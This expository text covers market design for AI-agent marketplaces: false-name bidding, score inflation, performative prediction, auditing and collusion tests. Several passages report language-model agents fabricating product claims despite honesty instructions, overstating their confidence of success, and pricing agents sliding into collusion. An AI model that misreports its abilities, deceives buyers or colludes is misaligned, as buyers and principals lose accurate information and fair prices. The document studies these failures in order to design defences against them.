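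If all the agents' preferences change in the same way, finding this policy requires tracking only how many agents have each ranking. With 20 agents and three options, this reduces the number of cases from 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, to 53,130. Parkes and Procaccia show that for a small, fixed number of options and types of agent, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of agents, as long as the reward doesn't depend on which agent holds which ranking.

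Some of these requirements withstand a compromised agent better than others. Suppose the platform wants to choose X. If the platform is only barred from choosing an option that every agent likes less than some particular alternative, the group loses that protection against X as soon as one compromised agent ranks X first. Requiring the platform to choose the Condorcet winner is safer, because the attacker has to change enough votes to defeat that winner. When there is no Condorcet winner, the platform can pick whichever option will move later preferences towards X.

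Both requirements also depend only on current preferences, not on whether an earlier choice shaped those preferences. Kulkarni and Neth's *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) also discusses cases in which following the usual requirements doesn't give the best long-run outcome. Parkes and Procaccia take the probabilities of change as given, and they don't address honest reporting because no reasonable voting rule is truthful without payments.

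### One principal behind several agents

A principal can also gain influence by registering more agents. If the principal that wants a budget of 9 registers two extra agents that also report 9, the reports become 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 5 to 8. With four extra agents, it rises to 9. Moving the median by one position takes two additional reports but only one altered report.

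Payments don't necessarily prevent a principal from gaining by using duplicate agents. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies bidders that use several identities, such as extra email addresses. In its example, a VCG auction sells two items. Principal A values each at 7 and the pair at 14, while B wants only the pair and values it at 12. If A uses one agent, it wins both items and pays 12, the value B loses. If A uses two agents that each bid 7 for a different item, they win both items and each pays 12 − 7 = 5, so A pays 10 in total.

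Higher false bids save even more:

| A's bids | Total payment | A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, honest values | 12 | 2 |
| Two agents, each bidding 7 for one item | 10 | 4 |
| Two agents, each bidding 12 for one item | 0 | 14 |

In the last row, neither agent seems to make anyone else worse off, because the other agent's bid already matches B's 12. The trick would work even if A valued each item at only 4. A would get both items for nothing, and welfare would fall from 12 to 8.

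Yokoo and colleagues call an auction *false-name-proof* if each bidder does best by reporting honestly through one identity. They prove that no such auction for combinations of items always gives the items to those who value them most. Their argument can be followed with the same numbers:

1. If two separate bidders each want one item at 7, an efficient auction gives them the items. Each would still win with a bid just above 5, so a truthful auction can't charge either much more than 5.
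2. A single bidder that wants both items at 7 each could pretend to be those two. To remove the incentive, the auction must charge it no more than about 10.
3. A bidder that values each item at 5.5 should lose to B, since 11 is less than 12. But by claiming to value each at 7, it wins both for about 10 and gains 1. The auction therefore isn't truthful.

Some narrower rules resist false names. In a second-price auction for one item, an extra bid from the same principal can raise the price it pays but never lower it. VCG is also safe if all reported values satisfy the *gross substitutes* condition, meaning that a higher price for some items never makes a bidder stop wanting the others. Identical items meet this condition if each additional one is worth no more than the last. B's all-or-nothing bid violates it, so a marketplace that relies on the condition would have to refuse such bids.

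Selling everything as one bundle is another option, but it wastes value when bidders want different items. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes an auction that produced more total value than bundling in simulations, although it doesn't guarantee the best allocation. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) identifies a condition called subadditivity that determines which allocation rules can resist false names.

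Rules that choose bidders at random need particular care because a bidder can raise its chance of winning by using extra identities. Yokoo and colleagues give the example of a seller that picks randomly among everyone willing to pay a fixed price. The random sales proposed earlier to help losing agents learn have the same weakness if one principal can enter several agents.

Verifying identities makes false names more expensive, but the cost has to be high compared with what a principal can gain over time. In the table, a second identity raises A's gain by as much as 12. If an identity costs 100 and can be reused, A recovers the cost after nine such auctions. A fee that high might exclude small, honest principals. Checking documents instead takes time and reduces principals' privacy, and a firm may still control several legally separate companies. The marketplace should verify the principal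 and link all its agents to it, because one principal could still run many agents if each were verified separately.

Verification also doesn't stop real bidders from colluding. In another example by Yokoo and colleagues, two bidders prefer different items. Each values its favourite at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. If they bid honestly in a VCG auction, each gets its favourite and pays 8. If both claim to want only their favourites, each still gets its favourite but pays nothing.

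### Filtering inconsistent reports

A verified agent may still be malicious. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) considers agents that exchange messages to find the outcome with the lowest total cost, without revealing their full cost functions. The mechanism's VCG payments require the agents to repeat the calculation with each participant left out in turn. For each calculation, the agents submit answers that should all be nearly the same, and a central authority takes the median.

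Repeating the calculation gives an agent a new way to attack its rivals. It can report its costs honestly in the main calculation but claim extremely low costs in the one that leaves out a particular rival. That rival then appears to have harmed the group and has to pay more. Zhong and Angeli show that without a safeguard, such attacks can drive out all but one agent, which then decides the outcome alone.

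The safeguard is a filter that checks whether all of an agent's messages could come from one convex cost function. The slope of a convex function never falls as the outcome rises. Suppose an agent's cost is the square of the outcome's distance from 9, so the slope is −8 at an outcome of 5 and −6 at 6. If the agent instead reported −8 at 5 and −12 at 6, no convex function would fit, and it would pay a penalty. An agent can still raise a rival's payment a little without triggering the filter, but not enough to make the rival better off leaving.

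Zhong and Angeli prove that honest reporting is then approximately best and that the approximation improves as the calculation runs longer. In a simulation with four electric cars sharing a charging schedule, a malicious car hurt itself more than it hurt the others. The proof requires strongly convex costs and assumes that agents avoid anything that could trigger the filter. It also covers only manipulations that agents choose before the calculation starts. Zhong and Angeli leave agents that adapt to their neighbours' messages, or whose objectives change halfway through, to future work.

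The filter also can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. Suppose the five agents from the budget example have squared costs, so the mean of their ideal points has the lowest total cost. If somebody alters the last agent before the start so that its ideal is 100 instead of 9, its messages still fit a convex function, and the outcome rises from 5.4 to 23.6. Its VCG payment rises from 3.24 to about 1,459. That payment would deter a principal that was lying deliberately, but an attacker doesn't care how much the agent's principal pays. A limit set outside the agent would help more. If the authority accepted only ideal points between 0 and 10, the altered agent could raise the outcome no higher than 5.6.

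## Using quality and reputation scores that agents learn to inflate

A filter that checks for contradictions can't detect an agent that exaggerates consistently. Marketplaces face the same difficulty when they rank sellers, because they usually can't observe quality directly and rely on a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for quality, such as a customer rating or a predicted success rate. Once the score affects who gets business, agents have a reason to raise it without improving quality.

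### How a score enters an auction

Suppose two sellers compete for the top place in a marketplace's search results. Each bids the most it will pay the marketplace per success, such as a completed sale. The marketplace multiplies each bid by the seller's score, which estimates the chance of success each time the listing appears. The seller with the higher result wins. For each success, it pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place.

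Seller A has a true quality of 0.9 and bids 1.0, while seller B has a true quality of 0.5 and bids 1.2. Each bids what a success is worth to it. With accurate scores, the product of score and bid is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins and pays 0.6/0.9, or 0.667. If B inflates its score to 0.8, its product rises to 0.96, so B wins and pays 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

| Expected amounts per appearance | A's gain | B's gain | Marketplace's revenue | Welfare |
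|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B's score inflated to 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| B's score inflated to 1.0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The bids are honest in every row, so a cap on bids wouldn't help. Inflating a score also lowers the winner's price, so even A has a motive to do it. With a score of 1.0, A would pay 0.60 per success instead of 0.667.

Charging per appearance would remove this motive. The winner would pay the runner-up's bid multiplied by the runner-up's score each time its own listing appeared, so B would pay 0.9 for an appearance worth 0.6 to it. Inflating the score would be like overbidding in a second-price auction. However, sellers would pay for appearances that lead to no sale, and would have to trust the marketplace to show their listings to suitable buyers.

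Neither rule stops the marketplace from inflating the runner-up's score. If it gave B a score of 0.74, A would still win but would pay 0.987 per success. The inflated score works like the fake rival bid in a sealed-bid auction, but would be harder for an outsider to detect because it looks like an honest prediction error.

### Why scores lose accuracy

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how this happens and how a designer should respond.

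Let q be a seller's quality and g its gaming ability, meaning how readily it inflates its score. Both are measured from their averages. They are independent and have a variance of 1. The marketplace estimates quality by multiplying the score x by a weight b. Sellers inflate more when the score matters more, so

x = q + bg.

The error in the estimate is

bx − q = −(1 − b)q + b²g.

Because q and g are independent, the average squared error is

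(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding differences in how much agents game their scores.

| Weight | How the marketplace arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1 |
| 1 | Uses data from before the score mattered | 1 |
| 0.68 | Refits the weight repeatedly | 0.32 |
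| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |

A weight of 1 is right for the original data because no seller has inflated a score yet. Once sellers respond to that weight, the marketplace does no better than if it had ignored the score. If it then collects new data and refits, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + b²), where b is the weight sellers were responding to.

The marketplace therefore lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5. Sellers then inflate less, so the scores become more informative and the next refit raises the weight to 0.8. Further refits give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight settles at about 0.68.

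A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the marketplace has, but a lower weight would produce better data. Reducing the weight to 0.59 lowers the error caused by uninformative scores from 0.32 to 0.26 and adds only about 0.03 of error from underusing the scores.

The marketplace has to resist refitting the weight afterwards. Once sellers have responded to a weight of 0.59, refitting would raise it to 0.74. The error would briefly fall to 0.26, then rise to 0.37 as sellers adjusted. Frankel and Kartik note that competition makes such restraint difficult. For example, a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to rivals that didn't.

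Inflation does this damage only because sellers differ in how much they inflate. If they all added the same amount, the marketplace could subtract it. Sellers who inflate more may also sell worse products, since those willing to buy fake reviews may also cut corners. In that case, the best committed weight is still below any positive weight at which refitting settles, but it can be above 1 if gaming is limited. The higher weight corrects for bad sellers' inflation, which makes differences in quality look smaller than they are.

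### When retraining doesn't settle

A model update can change how well agents game a score. Suppose an update triples the standard deviation of gaming ability in the example. The error becomes

(1 − b)² + 9b⁴.

If the marketplace keeps the weight of 0.59, the error rises from 0.29 to 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the score. Refitting doesn't solve the problem, because the weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. Once sellers have adjusted, the error is 5.2 at the higher weight and 0.76 at the lower one. If the marketplace commits to a single weight, the best choice is 1/3, which gives an error of 0.56.

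Computer scientists study such feedback under the name *performative prediction*, where using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a *stable point*, a model that is the best fit to the data it produces. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result, retraining converges to a single stable point if

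ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the error's slope can change. If agents respond too strongly, the guarantee no longer applies. In one toy example from the 2020 paper, retraining alternates forever between 1 and 0, although the best choice is 1/2.

A stable point can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where, for ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the model with the highest error once people have responded. A score that has stopped changing may therefore still be inaccurate, so a marketplace has to check it against an independent measure of quality.

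### Thresholds and scores with several inputs

Some scores lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a seller gets a "trusted" badge. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant changes its features, at a cost, to satisfy it. Jury wants its decisions to match Contestant's original features.

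Suppose a marketplace wants to give a badge to sellers with more than 100 genuine reviews. The badge is worth $200 to a seller, and a fake review costs $5. A seller will buy up to 39 fake reviews, because 40 would cost as much as the badge is worth. If the marketplace sets the threshold at 140 reviews, only sellers with at least 101 genuine reviews can profitably reach it. The badge again identifies the right sellers, but a good seller with 101 genuine reviews has to spend $195 on fake ones to get it.

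Hardt and colleagues show that a near-optimal rule is easy to compute when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of moving between two positions is a number for the new one minus a number for the old one, or zero if the result is negative. Buying reviews at a fixed price is an example. With general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a rule that no small change would improve is also computationally hard in the worst case.

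In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method was more accurate than a standard classifier, even with only a little gaming and somewhat wrong assumed costs. Combining the two classifiers often gave a good balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

Keeping the scoring rule secret offers only limited protection, because the rule may leak or agents may infer it from past decisions. Language models may weaken this protection further. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 advised people on which features to improve without seeing the exact scoring rule. In most settings, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response would have.

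Most reputation scores combine several measures, such as ratings, delivery times and refund rates. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies how to weight them when an intermediary publishes only the combined score and the buyer decides how to use it. The best linear score gives some measures less weight than the data support, to discourage manipulation, and gives others more so that it remains correct on average. Under an additional assumption about how the measures are related, a measure's weight must be reduced more if sellers differ more in their ability to manipulate it. The reduction must also be larger if the measure is more informative about quality, because buyers would otherwise rely on it heavily.

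Buyers predict quality more accurately from this score than from all the underlying data. If they saw the data, they would give the most informative measures full weight, and sellers would manipulate those measures more. A marketplace therefore has a reason to withhold some data from buyers' agents, although this makes the score harder for outsiders to check. The method also needs several measures, because with only one, buyers could undo any reduction in its weight. Ball finds that accuracy improves further if the marketplace can commit to the decision itself, such as the search ranking, rather than only to the score.

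Ball also cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one trained without considering it. This is evidence that the theory can work outside simple models, though the experiment tested people rather than AI agents.

### Mechanisms with predictions

A designer can also plan for a prediction to be completely wrong. A *mechanism with predictions* has a *consistency* guarantee, which applies when the prediction is correct, and a *robustness* guarantee, which applies however wrong the prediction is. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) introduced this approach for truthful mechanisms, using the problem of where to place a facility when people may lie about their locations.

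Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, apply it to the sale of one item to bidders who arrive and leave at different times. The seller has a prediction of the highest value among all the bidders. For any α between 0 and 1, up to rounding, they design an auction in which bidders do best by reporting their values, arrival times and departure times honestly. If values are randomly matched to arrival times, its expected revenue is at least:

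- α times the highest value if the prediction is correct;
- (1 − α²)/4 times the second-highest value whatever the prediction.

With 100 bidders and an α of 0.5, the auction works as follows:

1. The seller observes the values of the first 25 bidders to leave, without selling.
2. Until another 50 have left, it gives bidders the chance to claim the item if their value is at least the prediction.
3. After that, it offers the item at the highest value observed so far.

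If the two highest values are 10 and 8, the auction earns at least 5 on average when the prediction is correct and at least 1.5 when it is wrong. If the seller flipped a coin between trusting the prediction completely and ignoring it, the guarantee for a wrong prediction would be only 1. A seller that always trusted the prediction could earn 10, but would earn nothing if the prediction was too high.

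The revenue guarantee applies whether a prediction is wrong by accident or because somebody manipulated it. But the proof of honesty treats the prediction as fixed, so it doesn't cover predictions trained on the same bidders' earlier bids.

A designer can examine a quality score in the same way, by comparing it with no score at all. In the example with two sellers, ranking by bids alone would select B and produce welfare of 0.6, the same as with B's inflated score, so using the score does no harm. But if B's bid were 0.95, ranking by bids alone would select A and produce welfare of 0.9. An inflated score of 1.0 for B would then select B instead and reduce welfare to 0.475.

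### Sellers that invent product features

Language-model sellers often inflate their claims without being told to. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had them write product listings that competed for buyers. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings. Even when the sellers were instructed to be honest, fabrication rates under competition ranged from 63% to 80% across models.

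The simulated marketplace couldn't check sellers' claims and received only complaints. Some misled buyers complained, but so did some satisfied ones. A penalty proportional to complaints can therefore harm honest sellers. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the penalty equals the complaint rate, and each round reputation recovers 10% of the gap between its current value and the maximum of 1. An honest seller's reputation then settles at 0.5.

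Yang and colleagues propose the penalty

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ forgives the level of complaints that honest sellers would receive. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for highly rated sellers, because buyers examine their claims less carefully and so complain less when misled. With the λ of about 3.6 used in the experiments, a top-rated seller pays 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as a seller with no reputation.

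With all four models, this rule balanced protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers better than the other policies tested. It protected buyers mainly by reducing how much low-rated liars sold, which works only if those sellers can't return under new identities.

Sellers became much more honest when a fall in their reputation was also followed by a short note reminding them to reconsider what might have caused it. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt did not lead to the same self-correction. A marketplace can't add such a note to the instructions of an outside seller's agent, but it could send one whenever a rating falls.

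The allowance for mistaken complaints may be a weakness. Yang and colleagues report that their rule resists sellers that try to exploit it, but that resistance depends on how often misled buyers complain. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain and the allowance, τ, is 7.5%. If half of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 6% of buyers before complaints exceed the allowance. If only 11% complain, as might happen with a top-rated seller, it can mislead about 42%. The heavier penalty doesn't help while complaints stay below the allowance. It's also impossible to tell from complaints alone how often misled buyers stay silent, and Yang and colleagues had to assume a rate.

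### Agents that overstate their confidence

An agent offering to do a task may supply its own score by reporting how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who can do a task herself or pay an agent to attempt it. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, so only the risk of losing future work discourages it from exaggerating.

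In a two-period model where an agent reports to a user, consistently honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck. An agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, so it would have no reason to stay honest.

In the experiment, a language model played the agent and had access to its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so nearly all its misreporting was overstatement. The model exaggerated less than the theory predicted because it underestimated both how likely the user was to hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

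Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average confidence on correct answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 87% | 74% |

The second row is the most worrying for a marketplace, because users can't recover a distinction that the reports no longer make.

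Using the behavior measured in the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculated that exaggeration would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation for a simulated user who took reports at face value. A simulated user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss, which suggests that warning people about overconfident agents isn't enough. More capable agents did less harm in these calculations, but some loss remained even when every agent was highly capable.

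### Audits, score expiry, deposits and payment on outcomes

Audits are most useful when buyers can't judge quality themselves. A buyer may never discover that a product was never clinically tested, despite its description. In the auction example, B gains 0.15 per appearance from a score of 1.0. If each appearance has a 1% chance of being audited, the fine would have to exceed 15 to deter B, which is more than 12 times what a success is worth to B. Fines can be smaller if audits focus on the sellers who would profit most from exaggerating. Auditing top-rated sellers would also show how often the buyers they mislead stay silent. Auditing the marketplace's own scores could detect inflated runner-up scores.

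Score expiry removes old results, which may no longer describe a seller that has changed its agent or behavior. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback before leaving the site. A seller planning to leave has little reason to protect its reputation, and a long record can hide its recent decline.

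But letting old records expire can make a score easier to inflate. To raise an average from 0.5 to 0.8, fake successes must make up 60% of the record, which means 60 fakes if the score covers the last 100 sales and 600 if it covers the last 1,000. Bonatti and Cisternas, whose work is discussed by Ball and by Frankel and Kartik, find that giving less weight to recent behavior can make scores more informative because it weakens the motive to manipulate. Their model concerns consumers who change their purchases to get lower prices, so the result may not apply directly to sellers, but it suggests keeping a long record while a seller's agent is stable and starting a new one when the agent changes. The marketplace would have to verify each change before starting a new record, or sellers could use updates to erase bad records.

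Deposits work when a buyer can prove after a purchase that a claim was false. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents both bought and sold. When the market had only public ratings, sellers exploited the reputation system. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that a misled buyer could collect. The deposits still protected welfare when messages put sellers under financial pressure. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 human buyers and about 5,000 rounds of sales, in which staking money on claims also limited deception by AI sellers.

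Suppose a good product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. Passing off the bad product as good raises the seller's profit from $4 to $8. A $5 deposit makes this unprofitable only if more than 80% of buyers successfully challenge the claim. A $20 deposit lowers that threshold to 20%. A buyer who wins a challenge keeps the deposit, minus the cost of the challenge, so it has a reason to check the product. But a larger deposit ties up more of an honest seller's money and increases the damage from a mistaken ruling. Lei and colleagues assumed that challenges always revealed the truth.

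Paying agents for outcomes suits tasks whose success is quick and cheap to verify. A common tool is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) defines as one where an honest prediction is the only report that maximises the expected score. Under the Brier rule, an agent that reports a probability r of success receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if it succeeds and r² if it fails. If its true chance of success is 0.5, its average penalty is 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.34 for reporting 0.8.

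That difference of 0.09 won't deter an agent that earns a large fee by getting the work, so the fee itself should depend on the outcome. A principal that wants to delegate only tasks with more than a 60% chance of success could pay $4 for a success and charge $6 for a failure. An agent with an 80% chance then gains $2 on average, while one with a 30% chance loses $3 on average and is better off declining. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) offers another solution when several agents advise on a decision, which is to score them against one another in a zero-sum contest. This removes their incentive to influence the decision.

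An agent may also not know its own chance of success. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies how to design bounded payments that motivate an agent to pay for better information and then report honestly. Paying on outcomes can also exclude small sellers that can't afford a run of failures.

Where success is easy to verify, payment on outcomes is usually the best choice because it reduces the marketplace's need for a score. Deposits work better when only the buyer can discover a false claim, and audits work better when even the buyer can't. All three penalties assume that the agent, or a principal watching its results, responds to losing money. An agent that becomes overconfident after a faulty update may keep accepting tasks and paying for failures. The penalties still give the buyer some protection, but the agent's principal bears the loss until somebody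 stops the agent.

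## Testing the rules and revising them in a live market

Nobody can stop a faulty agent until they notice the fault, but a designer can find many faults before the market opens by simulating it with the agents likely to take part. The six tests below should run in order because later tests use earlier results as a baseline.

| Test | What to record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents and learning rules expected | Each model, version and algorithm, its share of trade, and what it sees after each round | The list includes agents that the rule's guarantee doesn't cover, or one provider supplies enough agents to decide outcomes |
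| 2. Run the market with honest instructions | Prices compared with the competitive price, and welfare as a share of its maximum | Prices settle at a level that favours the agents, or welfare stays low |
| 3. Let each principal in turn change its instructions | The most it gains, at its real value, once every agent has adapted | A gain clearly larger than the variation between runs |
| 4. Alter one agent's objective | Losses to its principal and to honest participants, and gains to anyone who could have caused the change | A loss above the limit set in advance |
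| 5. Replace a model partway through | The total loss, and the number of rounds until prices and welfare recover | No recovery, or a loss above the limit |
| 6. Make a proxy score less accurate | Welfare at each level of error | The score does worse than no score at an error that agents can cheaply cause |

The list in the first test should include slow and weak participants. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated a market for contracts that pay out if an event occurs. They compared continuous trading with batch clearing, in which everyone trades at one price at set times. With simple simulated agents, slow traders lost an average of 3.4 under continuous trading and gained an average of 9.2 under batch clearing. Without slow traders, the two rules gave the same results. When Claude models read the news and traded, slow traders lost money on average even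 with batch clearing.

In the third test, the designer can't try every false report, and a poor selection may miss the profitable ones. In the earlier second-price auction between learning agents, the principal with the lower value gained nothing from a slight exaggeration but profited from a large one. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) shows how to use sample data to choose a finite set of true and false values, and proves that the largest gain from misreporting within this set is close to the largest gain overall. With language models, the designer should also vary the wording of the instructions.

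The fourth test should raise the agent's apparent value in some runs and lower it in others, because a bid cap protects only against increases. In the sixth test, the designer can inflate one seller's score until the ranking changes. In the earlier two-seller example, this happens once seller B's score rises from 0.5 to more than 0.75. If a few fake reviews can raise B's score that far, the market needs a different score or a different way to charge sellers.

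### A test of whether firms would choose colluding agents

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, apply much of the first three tests to a market with two sellers. In a well-known earlier experiment, two Q-learning agents with the same settings trained together for about 1.5 million rounds before they settled on high prices. A real firm would more likely deploy an agent that had already finished training, and that agent would meet unfamiliar rivals. Luo and colleagues ask whether firms that want profit would still choose agents that collude. Their procedure has five steps:

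1. They train 500 pairs of Q-learning agents, which gives 1,000 pricing policies.
2. They select three groups of policies. "Less colluding" policies earn little with their training partners. "Colluding" policies earn a lot with their partners, but a well-prepared rival can exploit them. "Robustly colluding" policies earn a lot against both.
3. They combine each group with fast, medium or slow learning. Adding an agent that starts with random estimates gives ten options.
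4. They pair agents that didn't train together and let them compete for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.
5. They treat the average profits as payoffs in a meta-game in which each firm picks an option, and calculate its equilibria.

They measure collusion with the index

(r − r_N)/(r_M − r_N),

where r is the sellers' average profit, r_N is their profit at competitive prices and r_M is their profit at monopoly prices. If those two benchmarks are 10 and 14, an average profit of 12.8 gives an index of 70%. They also calculate how much a firm would lose by choosing each option when its rival plays the equilibrium.

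When costs were equal, both sellers chose colluding policies that learn fast in one equilibrium, and the index was about 70%. In another, they chose at random among three options, and the index was about 50%. Collusion didn't persist when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the lower-cost seller did better with a less colluding policy. In the earlier experiment, which gave both sellers the same algorithm settings, the index was about 76% with an even larger difference in costs.

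A designer shouldn't test an agent only against copies of itself. Two randomly initialised agents reached an index of about 65%, but most of the pretrained agents could exploit this kind of agent, so a firm would have little reason to choose it.

Luo and colleagues also tested six combinations of prompt and past history with GPT-5 mini, over 50 rounds. With no history and no advice about strategy, the agent charged the competitive price unless prices started high. But two agents that remembered games against opponents able to sustain cooperation came close to full collusion, and choosing either one was an equilibrium. Testing only agents that start with empty memories could therefore miss collusion among experienced agents.

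The result without history differs from the high prices that Fish and colleagues found with similar prompts. Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat that experiment because the original models were no longer available. The difference may therefore come from the models, which is another reason to test each new version.

These equilibria also depend on which options are on the list. Agents using an algorithm called UCB colluded more strongly with each other than Q-learning agents did. When Luo and colleagues added the randomly initialised Q-learning agent to the game with UCB agents, it became part of the equilibrium, even though it had done badly against other Q-learning agents. The analysis assumes that firms know each other's costs.

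### Measuring incentives once the market runs

A designer needs measurements from the live market as well as simulations. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that nobody can test more than a small share of the inputs a pricing algorithm might receive. Software can also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposes a measure of how well an auction rewards honest bidding. The auctioneer calculates it by simulating its own auction and doesn't need to compare that auction with an ideal one. The measure also covers auctions in which today's bids affect later reserve prices. The paper applies it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine.

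*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) proposes that advertisers test an auction by making small changes to their own bids, since they can't rerun it. Suppose an advertiser raises a random selection of its bids by 10%. If it then pays more for clicks that it would have won anyway, the auction isn't a pure second-price auction with a fixed reserve. If its reserve price rises the following week, the auctioneer may be using its earlier bids to set that price. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) develops statistical tests for effects over time. Such experiments can take a long time to produce reliable results, a problem that *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) addresses.

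A simulation that replays recorded auctions holds rivals' bids fixed, so it would show no gain from misreporting in a second-price auction, even among the learning agents whose principals gain by exaggerating. Detecting that gain requires the third test, in which the other agents adapt. None of these measurements can show whether an agent's bids reflect what its principal wants.

### Auditing algorithms from their own records

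Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that each seller's algorithm record its prices, the probability with which it chose each one, and the resulting sales. An auditor then uses these records to calculate the seller's *calibrated regret*. This is another name for swap regret, the stricter measure that also helps protect learning buyers. The calculation takes rivals' prices as given, so if a seller keeps its price high only because it fears a price war, the profit it gives up counts as regret.

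The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so the seller passes if any plausible cost would make its regret low. Suppose a seller always charges 10 and sells 50 units per round, and the records show that it would have sold 80 at a price of 9 and 20 at a price of 11. Charging 10 is better than charging 9 if

50(10 − c) ≥ 80(9 − c),

which requires a cost c of at least 7.33. It is better than charging 11 if c is at most 9.33. The seller therefore passes, because any cost between those two numbers would justify its price. If it would have sold 45 units at 11, it would fail, because no cost would then make 10 the best of the three prices.

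If the seller's real cost in this example is 4, it earns 300 per round at a price of 10 and could have earned 400 at 9, but it still passes the audit because it acts as if its cost were higher. A seller can also pass while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest that a platform that supplies the pricing software, and so records the costs sellers enter, could require competitive prices for those costs, but sellers could still enter false costs.

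The 2024 audit requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally so that the auditor can estimate sales at other prices. If the algorithm charges a price of 11 in 5% of rounds, the auditor counts each of those results 20 times. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove the need to try every price by calculating the highest regret consistent with the records. They also show that testing only for ordinary regret isn't enough, because an opponent can steer some algorithms that pass such a test into charging high prices.

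### Auctions that can change after the bids arrive

A designer who finds a problem will want to change the rules, but the possibility of a change affects what advertisers reveal beforehand. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) studies a game with four stages. The auctioneer first announces a reserve price. The advertiser then submits either a *marginal bid*, the most it will pay for any one sale, or a target average cost. The auctioneer may then change the reserve price, and finally the auction takes place.

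Suppose there is one advertiser, who values each sale at 1. The available sales total 1, and their minimum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the advertiser submits a marginal bid of b, the auctioneer raises the reserve to b. The advertiser then buys b sales at a price of b each and earns (1 − b)b. Its best bid is 0.5, which earns 0.25.

If the advertiser instead submits a target of 0.5, its agent buys every sale, since their average price is 0.5, and the advertiser earns 0.5. The auctioneer now has no reason to raise the reserve. With a reserve of 0.3, for example, the agent could buy only 90% of the sales while keeping the same average price, so revenue would fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

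| | Advertiser's profit | Auctioneer's revenue | Value of the sales bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal bid, reserve can change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Target cost, reserve can change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Either format, fixed reserve of 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

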